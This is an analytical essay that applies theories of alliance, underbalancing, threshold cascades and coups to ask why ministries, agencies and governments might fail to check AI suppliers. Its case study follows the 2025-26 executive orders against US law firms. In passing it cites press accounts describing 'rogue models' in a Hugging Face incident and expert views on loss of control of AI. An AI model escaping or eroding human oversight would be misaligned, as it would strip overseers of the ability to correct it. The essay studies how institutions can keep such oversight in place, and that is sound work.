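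Suppose a state wants a neighbouring province. It would accept losses of up to 8 to expand (x) and up to 5 to protect what it has (y), so its interest is x − y = +3, which makes it a jackal. A rising power offers it the province in return for military support that would bring losses of 4, including the risk of retaliation. The state accepts if it trusts the offer, because 4 is less than 8. It would refuse if the losses were 9, even though its interest would still be +3, so the formula cannot predict its choice without the losses that support would bring. Once the state has the province, it may want little else and have more to protect. If x falls to 3 and y rises to 8, its interest becomes −5, and it is no longer eager to join the rising power's next war.

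Subtracting y from x also discards useful information. A state with an x of 9 and a y of 8 gets the same score on Schweller's scale as one with an x of 2 and a y of 1, although his descriptions of the four types distinguish them. The first would fight hard for what it wants, while the second would hardly fight for anything and is more like a lamb.

Schweller wrote only about states, so applying the formula to a ministry extends his theory. Suppose the benefits ministry would pay up to €8 million a year for the time a better model would save, and up to €3 million a year to keep its power to inspect. Its interest is 8 − 3 = +5, in millions of euros. If the supplier offers early access to the better model in return for waiving inspections, the ministry will probably accept, although nobody has threatened it. If the model then wrongly stops thousands of payments and parliament demands an explanation,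 the ministry might value inspections at €10 million a year. Its interest would then be 8 − 10 = −2, and it would refuse the same offer.

These figures measure what the benefits and risks are worth to the ministry. Much of the harm from a faulty model falls on the people whose claims it rejects. Unless courts, voters or parliament make officials take that harm into account, y will be too low, and the ministry can benefit from a deal that is bad for the public.

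### Measuring interests before the choice

The theory becomes circular if x and y are inferred from the choice they are supposed to explain. Italy would have joined Germany because it was a jackal, and the evidence that it was a jackal would be that it joined Germany. Legro and Moravcsik, in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), raise this problem about a similar quantity, Joseph Grieco's k, which stands for a state's sensitivity to others gaining more than it does. They knew of no attempt to measure k independently of states' behaviour. Their objection to Schweller is that he relies on differences in what states want without a theory of where those differences come from.

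Gideon Rose made a similar criticism, which Rynning and Ringsmose (2008) discuss in *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist?* They report Schweller's position that he can explain the Second World War without knowing why Germany was strongly revisionist, as long as he knows that it was. This is reasonable for explaining a past war, but it does little to help predict which state will become dissatisfied next. Jason Davidson has tried to identify general causes of revisionism, but Rynning and Ringsmose are sceptical and would rather study each country's circumstances.

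Observers can look for evidence of x and y before a state acts, for example in its territorial claims, military spending and private diplomacy. But Schweller accepts Walt's argument that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938. If so, officials at the time could not have been sure that Germany was a wolf. Schweller also misjudged the future in 1994, when he thought the major powers were coming to agree on an acceptable status quo and would probably start managing international affairs together. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

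Even accurate values of x and y might not be enough. Savic and Shirkey describe Poland in the 1930s as largely satisfied with its borders, apart from small disputes with Czechoslovakia, including one over the area around Těšín. During the crisis of 1938, an aide to Poland's foreign minister Józef Beck told a senior British official that Poland would fight beside Britain and France if they resisted Germany, but would otherwise annex the Těšín area. Beck waited until Britain and France had given in to Hitler before sending Czechoslovakia an ultimatum. Poland's interests were the same in either case, but whether it balanced or acted like a jackal depended on what stronger states did.

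Schweller claims that states need not be threatened to join, but Carter finds that weak states join neighbouring aggressors when they face an external threat. Both can be right if most of those weak states are lambs, which Schweller expects to join partly out of fear. If so, his broader claim that states usually join for profit depends on how many joiners are lambs and how many are jackals, which he does not count.

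### Whether partners recruited by gain stay

Napoleon and Hitler both attracted partners with rewards and then attacked some of them. After defeating Russia at Friedland in 1807, Napoleon offered Tsar Alexander I a frontier on the Vistula and control over Finland and European Turkey. Alexander joined him against Britain and stayed loyal while France fought Austria in 1809, but Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union in 1941 while Stalin was still cooperating with him.

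Schweller treats these attacks as blunders that destroyed the source of each conqueror's success. But his own theory gives a reason to expect them, because a wolf values what it wants far more than what it has, and so may eventually want something that belongs to a partner. Savic and Shirkey agree that joining a very aggressive state is dangerous, but point out that a dissatisfied state may have no better option. It could hardly hide from a powerful conqueror, and opposing one would mean risking destruction to defend an order it dislikes.

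Staying out did not guarantee safety either. Savic and Shirkey list 15 cases since 1816 in which a state entered an ongoing war because it was attacked. Only two of these states had been bandwagoning beforehand, the Soviet Union in the Second World War and Greece in the First, though Greece had also made some attempts to stay out. Six had only been trying to stay out. The list does not show which policy was safer, because it omits the states that escaped attack.

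Partners can also abandon the leader. Bulgaria, Italy and Romania all joined Germany's side in the Second World War to gain territory and later changed sides. In 1500 France and Spain agreed to divide the kingdom of Naples, and then fought each other over it. Joiners are also not especially good at picking winners. In Savic and Shirkey's data, states that bandwagoned for territory won 12 times and lost 13 times, while states that balanced won 32 times, lost once and drew three times. This doesn't make balancing the easier option, because balancers are often powerful states whose entry can turn a likely defeat into a victory.

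Joining for gain seems to last longer when the leader keeps rewarding its partners and otherwise leaves them alone. Of the 26 cases in which states joined a war for rewards other than territory, 23 involved coalitions led by the United States. Thailand, South Korea and the Philippines joined the American side in Vietnam largely for economic and military aid, which they would receive whoever won. Promises of conquered land are riskier because they usually depend on victory. Savic and Shirkey expect leaders of intermediate strength to offer the largest rewards, since a weak leader may be unable to deliver them and a very strong one has little need to offer them.

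### Rewards and inevitability in AI

If institutions behave like the states in Schweller's theory, an AI company or government could use early access, lower prices or a share of the profits to recruit supporters that do not feel threatened. These rewards are more like American aid during the Vietnam War than conquered land, because institutions could enjoy them immediately, whichever company eventually won. Other institutions could join without a special deal because they believe one controller is bound to win and fear being left behind, much as Japan feared "missing the bus" in 1940. A regulator watching only for threats would miss both kinds of support. Either kind could disappear quickly if a rival offered more or began to look like the winner, provided that the institutions were still able to switch.

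## Why a recognised danger can go unanswered

The benefits ministry could also fail to check its supplier even if it neither fears the supplier nor wants anything from it. Its officials might agree that the model is faulty but disagree about the remedy, or the minister might not want a scandal before an election. *Unanswered Threats* (Schweller, 2004) examines similar failures by states, known as underbalancing. These include failing to recognise a threat and responding to one in "paltry and imprudent ways".

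His 2006 book of the same name defines underbalancing more narrowly. The aggressor must be dangerous and impossible to appease, and the state's own efforts must be essential to deter or defeat it. By this definition, Britain and France could underbalance against Hitler, but Denmark hardly could, because it could do little to stop him.

Structural realists such as Waltz usually treat a state as a single actor. Schweller thinks their predictions work best when a state acts almost like one, and he blames underbalancing on four kinds of domestic weakness. R. McKay Stangler, reviewing Schweller's book for E-International Relations, explains that disagreement and division among elites mainly reduce a state's willingness to resist, while a divided society and an insecure government mainly reduce its ability to raise the resources it needs.

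### Four domestic obstacles

Elites agree about a threat, in Schweller's sense, if they share a view of whether there is a problem, what kind it is and what would solve it. French leaders in the 1930s had no such shared view. *Unanswered Threats*, another review of the book, by Luke Herrington in E-International Relations, describes three camps. Optimists thought Hitler was only grandstanding, and realists thought that only the threat of war would stop him. Pessimists also considered him dangerous, but would have let him have Eastern Europe to keep peace in the West. The realists and pessimists therefore both recognised the danger but wanted opposite policies. British leaders eventually agreed that Germany was a threat, but some preferred a more active form of appeasement while others backed Churchill's call for an alliance with France and the Soviet Union.

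Elite cohesion is leaders' ability to work together, whatever they think of a particular threat. Lasting divisions over party, religion or ideology can tempt politicians to use a foreign danger against their domestic rivals, and government departments may pursue separate goals. France changed its prime minister 35 times between the wars, which left little time to carry out any policy. Herrington reports Schweller's view that French policy mixed balancing, buck-passing, bandwagoning and appeasement as a result.

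Schweller also compares two earlier periods in France. Between 1877 and 1898, republicans and opponents of the Church feared that military spending would help royalists and Catholics regain their position. After 1898 those groups lost influence, the economy grew quickly, and France put more effort into balancing against Germany. The comparison is useful because the country and its main rival stayed the same. But the dates do not fit perfectly, because France concluded its alliance with Russia in 1894, when, by Schweller's account, it was still too divided to balance effectively.

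Social cohesion depends on how strongly people feel they belong to the same political community and accept its institutions. A deeply divided society may resist paying for defence, and in the worst case a foreign threat may push it towards surrender or civil war. Class and ideological conflict weakened France in this way. Britain was less divided, but during the Depression its voters wanted social programmes more than weapons, and its leaders did not want to risk political stability at home for greater security abroad.

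A vulnerable government may also hold back because it lacks the authority to raise taxes or fears that an army it mobilises will turn against it. In Steven David's theory of omnibalancing, leaders respond to domestic danger by appeasing a foreign power, but a frightened government can also do nothing. Britain was not close to revolution, but according to Stangler, Schweller argues that Neville Chamberlain had a political interest in a peaceful settlement with Germany and that electoral calculation influenced his opposition to Churchill.

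These obstacles can disappear quickly. Schweller argues that Brazil and Argentina were both too fragmented to respond properly to Paraguay in the 1860s. Paraguay's leader, Francisco Solano López, assumed that Argentina was still as divided as it had been in the 1850s and invaded it. In 1865 Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay allied against him, and they eventually won the war. Stangler considers this the book's weakest case, partly because it doesn't fit the causal scheme perfectly.

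He also objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose with hindsight. Schweller concedes that intentions are hard to infer from behaviour at the time, but still hopes his framework can guide decisions as events unfold. Schweller's four factors also overlap, since frequent changes of prime minister can count as evidence of both a fragmented elite and a vulnerable government. This makes almost any slow response easy to explain. A fairer test would measure states' divisions before a crisis and include divided states that resisted anyway, as Iran did in 1946.

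### Waiting for another state to act

Domestic division explains some inaction, but some leaders also wait because they expect another country to counter the threat. Christensen and Snyder tried to explain why the European powers did this before the Second World War but not before the First.

Waltz argued that a system with several great powers encourages two opposite mistakes. States may pass the buck, or they may depend so heavily on an ally that they follow it into a reckless war, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging. Waltz's theory allows for both mistakes but cannot predict which one states will make. Christensen and Snyder therefore added leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage, an idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis.

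If attack looks easy, an ally could collapse within weeks, so its partners have to help immediately. If defence looks easy, the threatened country can probably hold out alone, and fighting will exhaust the aggressor even if it wins, so other states can save their strength by waiting. The mistakes of rushing in and of waiting should both be less tempting in a system with only two great powers, because neither power needs allies to survive and no smaller state could resist the other in its place.

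Russia's behaviour in 1914 fits this account. Its planners expected Germany to attack France first, which gave Russia a chance to wait while the other two wore each other down. But they feared that France would fall quickly and leave Germany free to turn east. Russia invaded East Prussia in August, before its army had finished mobilising, and the Germans destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain could be more cautious because the Channel protected it, and at first it committed only about four divisions.

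Stalin was in a similar position by the end of 1939 but made the opposite choice. He believed France and Britain could resist Germany for a long time without Soviet help. According to Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin reacted to the fall of France in 1940 by asking, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

France had already missed a better opportunity. Hitler would have needed most of his army to conquer Czechoslovakia in September 1938, leaving France with a seven-to-one advantage in the west, but France would not fight without British help. When France declared war a year later, Germany had 35 divisions available in the west instead of eight, and its western fortifications had grown from 517 bunkers to 11,283. The British force that France had waited for still had only four divisions by May 1940.

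Leaders in both periods badly misjudged the balance between attack and defence. Defenders had the advantage in 1914, while conditions in the late 1930s were much better for attackers. Christensen and Snyder therefore base their explanation on what leaders believed, and they attribute those beliefs to the lessons of the previous war and to how much control civilians had over the military.

They argue that this explanation works better than the obvious alternative, which is that states resist when they expect to be attacked next and pass the buck when they expect another state to be attacked first. Russia, for example, tightened its alliance with France even after concluding that Germany would attack France first. They also reject the idea that ideology kept France and the Soviet Union apart in the 1930s, because republican France had earlier allied closely with the tsar.

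A more serious problem is that leaders may adopt a belief to justify a decision they have already made. During the 1938 crisis, the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that an attack on Germany's western defences would be "a modernized Somme", but he told Chamberlain that a joint British and French attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder acknowledge that the wish to pass the buck seems to have influenced such estimates. But they think French leaders also sincerely believed that France and Britain together could hold Germany off. In their view, a government that only wanted to avoid casualties would never have guaranteed Poland in 1939. The guarantee is a good reason to think that French leaders had a strategy, but it does not show that faith in defence caused their earlier delay.

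Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the logic of chain-ganging, the other half of the theory, is flawed and that the First World War did not begin this way. Snyder and Christensen (2011), in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, reply that they were explaining why European wars spread across the continent, not why they started. Most of their original article supports this reading, but it also called the war "largely the result of a spiral process", so Tierney's interpretation is understandable. The dispute has little effect on their account of buck-passing in the 1930s, although two wars are little evidence for a general theory.

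Christensen and Snyder's account and Schweller's can both be right about the same government. A cabinet may choose to wait partly because voters dislike rearmament, and then find military reasons for waiting. But the three scholars disagree about some of the evidence. Schweller treats Britain's investment in air defence as a half measure. Christensen and Snyder point out that by mid-1939 Chamberlain believed a German air attack would probably fail, which allowed him to guarantee Poland with less fear of immediate casualties. The spending could therefore have been a substitute for confronting Germany or preparation for it.

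### Telling inaction from joining

A government that underbalances or passes the buck has not joined the rising power, but its hesitation can help that power much as its support would. Britain and France did not send Hitler troops or ask for a share of his conquests, and both declared war on him in 1939. Their earlier inaction helped him, though. When Germany took over Czechoslovakia, it gained the Škoda arms works and removed a potential opponent with 34 divisions. By 1941, 40 percent of German steel production came from outside Germany's 1937 borders.

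Institutions that cannot check an AI supplier need a different remedy from those that have agreed not to. More money for inspectors would help a benefits ministry that cannot afford the checks, but it would do little for one that has traded its inspection rights for a discount.

Internal records are probably the best evidence. If the ministry has repeatedly asked the treasury for inspectors and been refused, it is underbalancing. If its officials discuss what the supplier will offer them for dropping the inspection, they are bandwagoning. If the ministry is passing the buck, the records should show it urging the European Commission to investigate, or citing the Commission's powers as a reason not to act itself.

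Without such records, an outsider can watch what happens when circumstances change. A ministry that starts inspecting as soon as it gets the money was probably short of money. If it has the staff and a clear reason to inspect but still refuses, its relationship with the supplier becomes a more likely explanation. If it resumes inspections after the supplier withdraws a discount, it was probably siding with the supplier for gain. This evidence is imperfect because several things may change at once, officials may have mixed motives, and a minister who wants to please the supplier can blame a tight budget.

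### The four factors as a checklist for AI policy

Schweller developed his four factors to explain how states respond to military threats. Applying them to AI policy is an extension of his theory, not one of his findings.

| Possible obstacle | What to ask about AI policy |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among elites | Do officials and their expert advisers agree about the danger and what would reduce it? |
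| Divided elites | Can parties, departments and levels of government carry out a policy together? |
| Divided society | Would the public accept the costs and trust the state with new powers? |
| Vulnerable government | Could checking AI companies cost leaders their jobs? |

Finding obstacles to a response with the checklist does not show that a response is necessary. A government is underbalancing only if the threat is real, and experts disagree about how serious some of the dangers from AI are. In the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, expert views ranged from considering loss of control of AI implausible to considering it likely. If the sceptics are right, a government too divided to act may have avoided an expensive overreaction.

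In the United States, there is also disagreement about what caused particular incidents. Press accounts of the Hugging Face incident describe rogue models, which points to limits on what companies may build, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski emphasise human failures, which points to better security at the companies. But officials can act without settling every dispute. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, for example, ostensibly concerned only the narrower problem of cyber security.

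American political divisions over AI regulation partly cut across party lines. In May 2025 the Republican-led House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In July the Senate, also Republican-led, voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. These disputes pit the White House against states and divide Republicans, so a shift in power between the parties might not resolve them.

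Fear of losing an AI race also leads people to disagree about which threat comes first. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Officials who consider Chinese AI the greater danger may see American companies as the best means of resisting it and so oppose restricting them. Their government could then be balancing against China while underbalancing against controllers at home. Christensen and Snyder's theory suggests a similar result. If an early lead in AI could be decisive, supporting a national champion at once looks safer than waiting, much as helping France at once looked safer to Russia in 1914.

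Public division is a less convincing explanation because worry about AI is widespread in the United States, though people may still disagree about what they would give up to reduce the risk. Politicians' fear of losing office may matter more. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fundraising network with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. A legislator who stays silent to avoid becoming the network's target is vulnerable in Schweller's sense, while one who drops a proposal in return for its support is closer to bandwagoning for gain.

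Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models and won a majority of more than 150 seats in July 2024, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to create them. By then, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed a call for binding rules. The opposition could not have blocked a bill in the Commons, although a prime minister with a large majority can still face opposition from their own party. Britain also had technical expertise, which a government institute later demonstrated when it tested Kimi K3.

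The four factors may miss the main reason for the delay. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration. If that was the decisive reason, Britain was accommodating a stronger state, which is closer to bandwagoning than to underbalancing. Cabinet papers might show whether it was. Until they are public, the best evidence would be whether ministers press ahead with binding rules when Washington no longer objects.

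## Why institutions within one country follow one another

Britain has to allow for Washington's reaction partly because no court has authority over both governments. Courts do have authority over both a ministry and a domestic AI supplier, which is the main difficulty in applying theories about states to agencies and firms. Waltz expected states to balance, but rivals inside a country to bandwagon.

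### Why losing is safer at home

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz compared states with candidates for the leadership of a political party. The candidates may work together against a front-runner at first, but once one of them looks likely to win, nearly all the others join that candidate. Waltz thought this was sensible where even the losers can gain and losing does not threaten their security. A defeated candidate might get a cabinet post and can run again, but a defeated state might lose its territory or independence, and no higher authority will restore them.

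This suggests that domestic institutions may join a stronger power earlier than states do. A benefits ministry that waives its right to inspect its supplier can expect parliament to restore it if something goes wrong, and may get a better deal by agreeing before other ministries do. But this holds only if the supplier still has to obey parliament. If the supplier becomes too important to switch off, or its political allies can block enforcement, the ministry will have given up its own means of resisting before it learns that the law no longer protects it.

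Germany's Centre Party made a mistake of this kind. It trusted Hitler's promises to respect the churches and other institutions, and on 23 March 1933 it voted for the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament. The party dissolved itself on 5 July, and nine days later the government banned all parties except the Nazis. Some Centre deputies were probably also afraid to vote no, because the police had already arrested many Communist deputies and stormtroopers were in the building.

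Waltz's comparison fits some institutions better than others. Candidates for a party leadership all want the same job, but a ministry does not want to become an AI company. A ministry that stops inspecting also loses some of its own authority, so its officials have a reason to resist that a defeated candidate lacks.

### Ambition and party loyalty

In *Federalist* No. 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison argued that each branch of government needs its own powers and that its officials need personal motives for defending them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. If Madison was right, institutions within one country should check each other even though losing would not destroy them.

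The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes disputed this in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). Politicians win office through parties, so a member of Congress often gains more from the success of a president of the same party than from the power of Congress. Levinson and Pildes found that rivalry between the branches varies greatly with party control and can almost disappear when one party controls both. Their argument is convincing for legislators, but it applies less to judges with lifetime appointments, who do not need their party's help to keep their jobs.

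Agencies are probably the institutions most likely to follow one another, because a president can dismiss many of their leaders. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in federal departments. Eight of them sued. In September, a judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate the inspectors. If one president can remove the heads of ten agencies that each have the right to inspect an AI supplier, those agencies may provide far fewer than ten independent checks.

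### How one agency can change what nine others do

Even agencies that have no common superior may follow one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model also applies to agencies deciding whether to stop inspecting an AI supplier.

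Suppose ten agencies have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The agency with a threshold of 0 gives way without waiting for anyone. The agency with a threshold of 1 then gives way. Two have now given way, so the agency with a threshold of 2 follows, and so on until all ten have given way.

Now suppose the second agency has a threshold of 2 instead of 1. The first agency still gives way, but every remaining agency is waiting for at least two others, so the process stops after one. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Nine of the ten agencies have the same thresholds in both cases, but an observer who saw ten surrenders in one country and one in another might conclude that their officials had very different attitudes to oversight.

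The outcome depends greatly on which agency becomes more stubborn. If the agency with a threshold of 5 raises it to 6, the process stops after five agencies have given way. Strengthening the agency with a threshold of 9 saves only that agency. A government with a small budget for protecting oversight might therefore do best to spend it on the agencies most likely to give way first, if it can identify them.

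A group that looks stable, like the more stubborn one, can collapse because one member changes. Suppose its toughest agency, with a threshold of 9, gets a new director who drops inspections for unrelated reasons. Two agencies have now dropped inspections, which is enough for the two with thresholds of 2 to do the same. That brings the total to four, and the other six follow.

Granovetter's model does not explain where thresholds come from. One official may follow other agencies because their decisions suggest that inspections are unnecessary, while another may follow because a mistake is less risky when everyone else is making it. Evidence that the supplier's AI model is faulty might persuade the first official to inspect it, but not the second. The simple version of Granovetter's model also assumes that agencies can see what the others have done and give each decision equal weight. A small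 agency may pay far more attention to the treasury than to another small agency.

### When insisting on inspection is worth the cost

In the threshold model, each institution that surrenders makes others more likely to surrender. But an agency can also neglect its inspections because it expects other agencies to do them. A second example includes both possibilities.

Suppose six agencies use the same AI supplier. The supplier will accept inspection if at least four of them insist on it, because it cannot do without that many customers. All six then gain 10, including any that did not insist. Each agency that insists loses 2 in staff time and goodwill. If fewer than four insist, the supplier refuses, and each agency that insisted loses 2 more because the supplier gives it worse service.

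For any one agency, the result of insisting depends on how many of the other five do so:

- If exactly three others insist, the agency makes the difference between failure and success. It gains 10 and pays 2, so it is better off by 8.
- If two or fewer insist, the attempt fails anyway, and the agency loses 4.
- If four or five insist, the attempt succeeds without it, and the agency has spent 2 for nothing.

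If K is the number of other agencies that insist, the change in the agency's expected payoff from insisting is

8 × P(K = 3) − 4 × P(K ≤ 2) − 2 × P(K ≥ 4).

Suppose each of the other five agencies independently insists with a probability of 60 percent. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, so the probability that exactly three insist is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 0.346. The probability that two or fewer insist is about 0.317, and the probability that four or more do is about 0.337. The formula gives 2.76 − 1.27 − 0.67, or about +0.82, so the agency should insist. The table repeats the calculation for a more pessimistic and a more optimistic agency.

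| Chance that each other agency insists | Exactly three others insist | Two or fewer insist | Four or five insist | Change in payoff from insisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.2% | 83.7% | 3.1% | −2.35 |
| 60% | 34.6% | 31.7% | 33.7% | +0.82 |
| 90% | 7.3% | 0.9% | 91.9% | −1.29 |

The agency gains from insisting only when the probability is between roughly 49 and 79 percent. At 30 percent it stays quiet because the attempt will probably fail whatever it does, while at 90 percent it free-rides because the others will almost certainly succeed without it. Encouraging news about other agencies could therefore lead a pessimistic agency to insist, but too much of it might lead a confident one to leave the work to them.

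The two problems partly need different remedies. A law against retaliation would remove the extra loss of 2, but insisting would still leave the agency worse off by 0.68 at a probability of 30 percent, because it would probably spend 2 on a failed attempt. Agreeing in advance which four agencies will insist works better. Each of the four knows that the attempt will fail if it drops out, so keeping the agreement is worth 8 to it if it trusts the other three. Making inspection a legal duty could solve both problems. A penalty of 3 for agencies that fail to insist would make insisting worthwhile at all three probabilities in the table, but someone would have to enforce it.

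The numbers are invented, and the assumption that the agencies decide independently is unrealistic. If they watch one another and tend to make the same choice, the chance that exactly three others insist will often be lower, which makes both despair and free-riding more tempting. The calculation also leaves out officials who would inspect because they think it is their duty, whatever the consequences.

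### Coups and the appearance of certainty

Military coups are a more dangerous situation in which people's best choice depends on what others do. For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and conducted about 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups, mainly in Ghana. He argued that most officers want above all to avoid fighting the rest of the army, so they support whichever side they expect the others to support. As a result, he argued, neither the size of each side's force nor the government's popularity usually decides the outcome.

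The plotters therefore have to make their success look certain. Singh found that coups tended to succeed when their leaders could do this, which helps explain why plotters so often seize radio stations. A broadcast reaches every barracks at once, and each officer knows that the others have probably heard it too. An officer who privately opposes the coup may give in because there seems to be no resistance to join, even though many others may be giving in for the same reason.

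The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, which Singh also examined, shows that senior rank is not enough for a coup to succeed. The plotters included the vice president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but the attempt collapsed within three days. The vice president's hands had trembled at the plotters' televised press conference, and the state evening news had shown Boris Yeltsin on a tank, calling for resistance.

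Singh presents strong evidence that expectations matter, but their effect is hard to separate from that of force. Generals succeed more often than junior officers, perhaps because they can summon commanders to a meeting and speak for the whole army, or perhaps because they control more troops. A strong faction is also more likely to capture a radio station in the first place. His interviews help because participants could describe what they believed at the time, though people may remember a coup differently once they know who won.

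Unlike soldiers in a coup, officials deciding whether to inspect an AI supplier do not risk being shot, and they have more time to find out what other agencies will do. But publicity could still affect their decisions. A supplier that wants fewer inspections has a reason to announce every agency that waives them and keep quiet about those that refuse. An agency that refuses can help the others by announcing its refusal.

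### American law firms under presidential orders

A 2025 case unrelated to AI shows how private institutions responded when a much stronger power threatened them one after another. In March and April, President Trump issued executive orders against five large law firms, mostly over their links to his political opponents and to lawyers who had investigated him. The orders suspended the lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Four of the five firms sued and the other settled. Eight more firms made deals to avoid an order.

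Perkins Coie, the first of the five, sued on 11 March, and a judge blocked part of the order the next day. Paul Weiss received an order on 14 March but settled six days later. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, among other concessions, and Trump withdrew the order. So when Paul Weiss settled, it already had some evidence that the courts would protect it.

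Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that the firm might not survive a long dispute with the government. He said that clients had told the firm they would leave, and that they would see it as unwelcome in Washington even if it won in court. He also complained that rival firms had tried to recruit its clients and lawyers instead of supporting it. Karp had an obvious interest in making the settlement look unavoidable, but the danger was real. The day before the settlement, Paul Weiss had told a court that one client had already dropped the firm because of the order.

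The firms that sued faced similar risks. *Courts Grant TROs to Jenner & WilmerHale Against Trump Executive Orders* reports that 21 of WilmerHale's 25 largest clients were government contractors, and that these clients provided 30 percent of its revenue. JURIST's *US federal court permanently blocks executive order targeting law firm* (2025) reports that Jenner & Block earned 40 percent of its income from government contractors. Dependence on such clients therefore does not by itself explain why some firms sued and Paul Weiss did not.

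The firms that sued argued that giving in would do more damage than fighting. Perkins Coie said it was defending its clients' freedom to choose a lawyer without fear of punishment. A firm that gives in also has a harder time convincing clients that it will stand up for them. That concern probably mattered most to Susman Godfrey, which specialises in trials. Several of the firms that settled, such as Kirkland & Ellis and Simpson Thacher, rely heavily on mergers and other corporate deals that often need the government's approval.

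The eight firms that settled in advance had no order to challenge in court, so they could either make a deal or wait and hope that no order came. Skadden promised $100 million of free work on 28 March, the day judges temporarily blocked most of the orders against Jenner & Block and WilmerHale. Willkie and Milbank followed within a week, and five more firms settled on 11 April. By then judges had given at least some protection to Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block and WilmerHale. The nine deals came to $940 million.

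Trump publicised the agreements and said that law firms were asking, "Where do I sign?" Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reports that Paul Clement, who argued the four firms' appeal, told the court that the administration had "shouted from the rooftops" partly to draw other firms into deals. Clement was paid to make that case, but the tactic he described is the one Singh found in coups. The tactic could also create what Schweller calls a "wave of the future", although the law firms seem to have acted much more from fear than from enthusiasm.

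The sequence of one deal, then three more, then five on a single day fits Granovetter's model, but the firms may instead have been responding to the same pressure. On 17 March, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission wrote to 20 firms demanding information about their diversity programmes, and six of the eight firms that settled in advance were on its list. The letters cannot be the whole explanation, because 12 of the 20 firms neither received an executive order nor made a deal. One of those 12, Cooley, represented a firm that was suing.

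Rachel Cohen, a lawyer who had left Skadden in protest, and the law professor Kevin Cope described the firms' situation in *Slate* as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by settling, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none settled. This fits the free-riding part of the problem. If one firm's lawsuit discourages further orders, every firm benefits, but only the firm that sued bears the burden. However, the lawsuits did not need four participants, as inspection did in the six-agency example. A firm could win a ruling against its own order even if all the others had settled. Courts can reduce despair by letting one institution resist successfully on its own.

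#### What the courts have decided

All four firms that sued won in the district courts. Judges permanently blocked the orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block and WilmerHale in May 2025, and the one against Susman Godfrey in June. JURIST reports that Judge John Bates found the order against Jenner & Block forced the firm to "change its speech or suffer a serious injury to its livelihood". Republican presidents had appointed two of the four judges, including Bates, which supports the view that party loyalty has less influence on judges with lifetime appointments than on members of Congress.

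The government appealed, then told the appeals court on 2 March 2026 that it would drop the appeals, which would have left the firms' victories in place. It reversed that decision within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. Two weeks later, the court let the appeals continue. The International Bar Association's *US presidency* quotes Lauren Stiller Rikleen, who leads a group supporting the firms, as saying that the president's litigation history is "to use time to his advantage". Delay favours the stronger side because a firm that sues may have to reassure its clients for more than a year, while a firm that settles gets relief immediately.

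A three-judge panel heard the appeals on 14 May 2026. The government focused on security clearances, arguing that courts have no authority to review the president's decisions about them. Two judges asked how far that power would go, for instance whether a president could deny clearances to a group because of its race. One lawyer who followed the hearing told Bloomberg Government that the government's best hopes were a dissent from the panel's one Trump appointee or a ruling that revived only the part on clearances. Even a partial government victory could matter, because a lawyer without a clearance cannot handle some national security cases.

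Observers expected a decision within weeks. The Knight Institute's *Amicus Brief* in a companion case, about the lawyer Mark Zaid's security clearance, lists that case as argued the same day and awaiting decision. In December 2025, a district court had temporarily protected Zaid's clearance too.

#### What happened to the firms

Settling had not turned out too badly for the firms that did it, according to the legal commentator David Lat, whose view Masnick (2026) reports in *paul weiss*, a page of Techdirt posts openly hostile to the deals. Masnick adds that it is unclear how much of the promised free work the firms have done. But the deals also had drawbacks. Several prominent partners left Paul Weiss, and 11 companies, including Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, were reportedly moving work from firms that had settled to firms that had not. This suggests that a firm could also lose clients'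 work by settling, although Karp gave clients' reactions as a reason to settle.

More firms gave way than made deals. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but few of the largest did. Reuters found that by the end of July 2025, 46 of the 50 highest-earning American firms had removed or changed material about diversity on their websites, and 17 had edited descriptions of their free legal work in areas such as immigration. It also found that the number of major firms challenging government policies in court had fallen sharply. Some firms that kept doing such work asked for anonymity, which protected them but made resistance look rarer than it was. Not every firm that made a deal submitted completely, since Skadden and Milbank later joined efforts to challenge the administration.

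Congress did much less than the courts. Representative Jamie Raskin and Senator Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, asked the White House and the firms for details of the deals and called the first replies "inadequate". As members of the minority party, they could not compel answers. Republicans controlled the committees that could, which is the situation Levinson and Pildes described. Opposition parties have more power in some other countries. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry.

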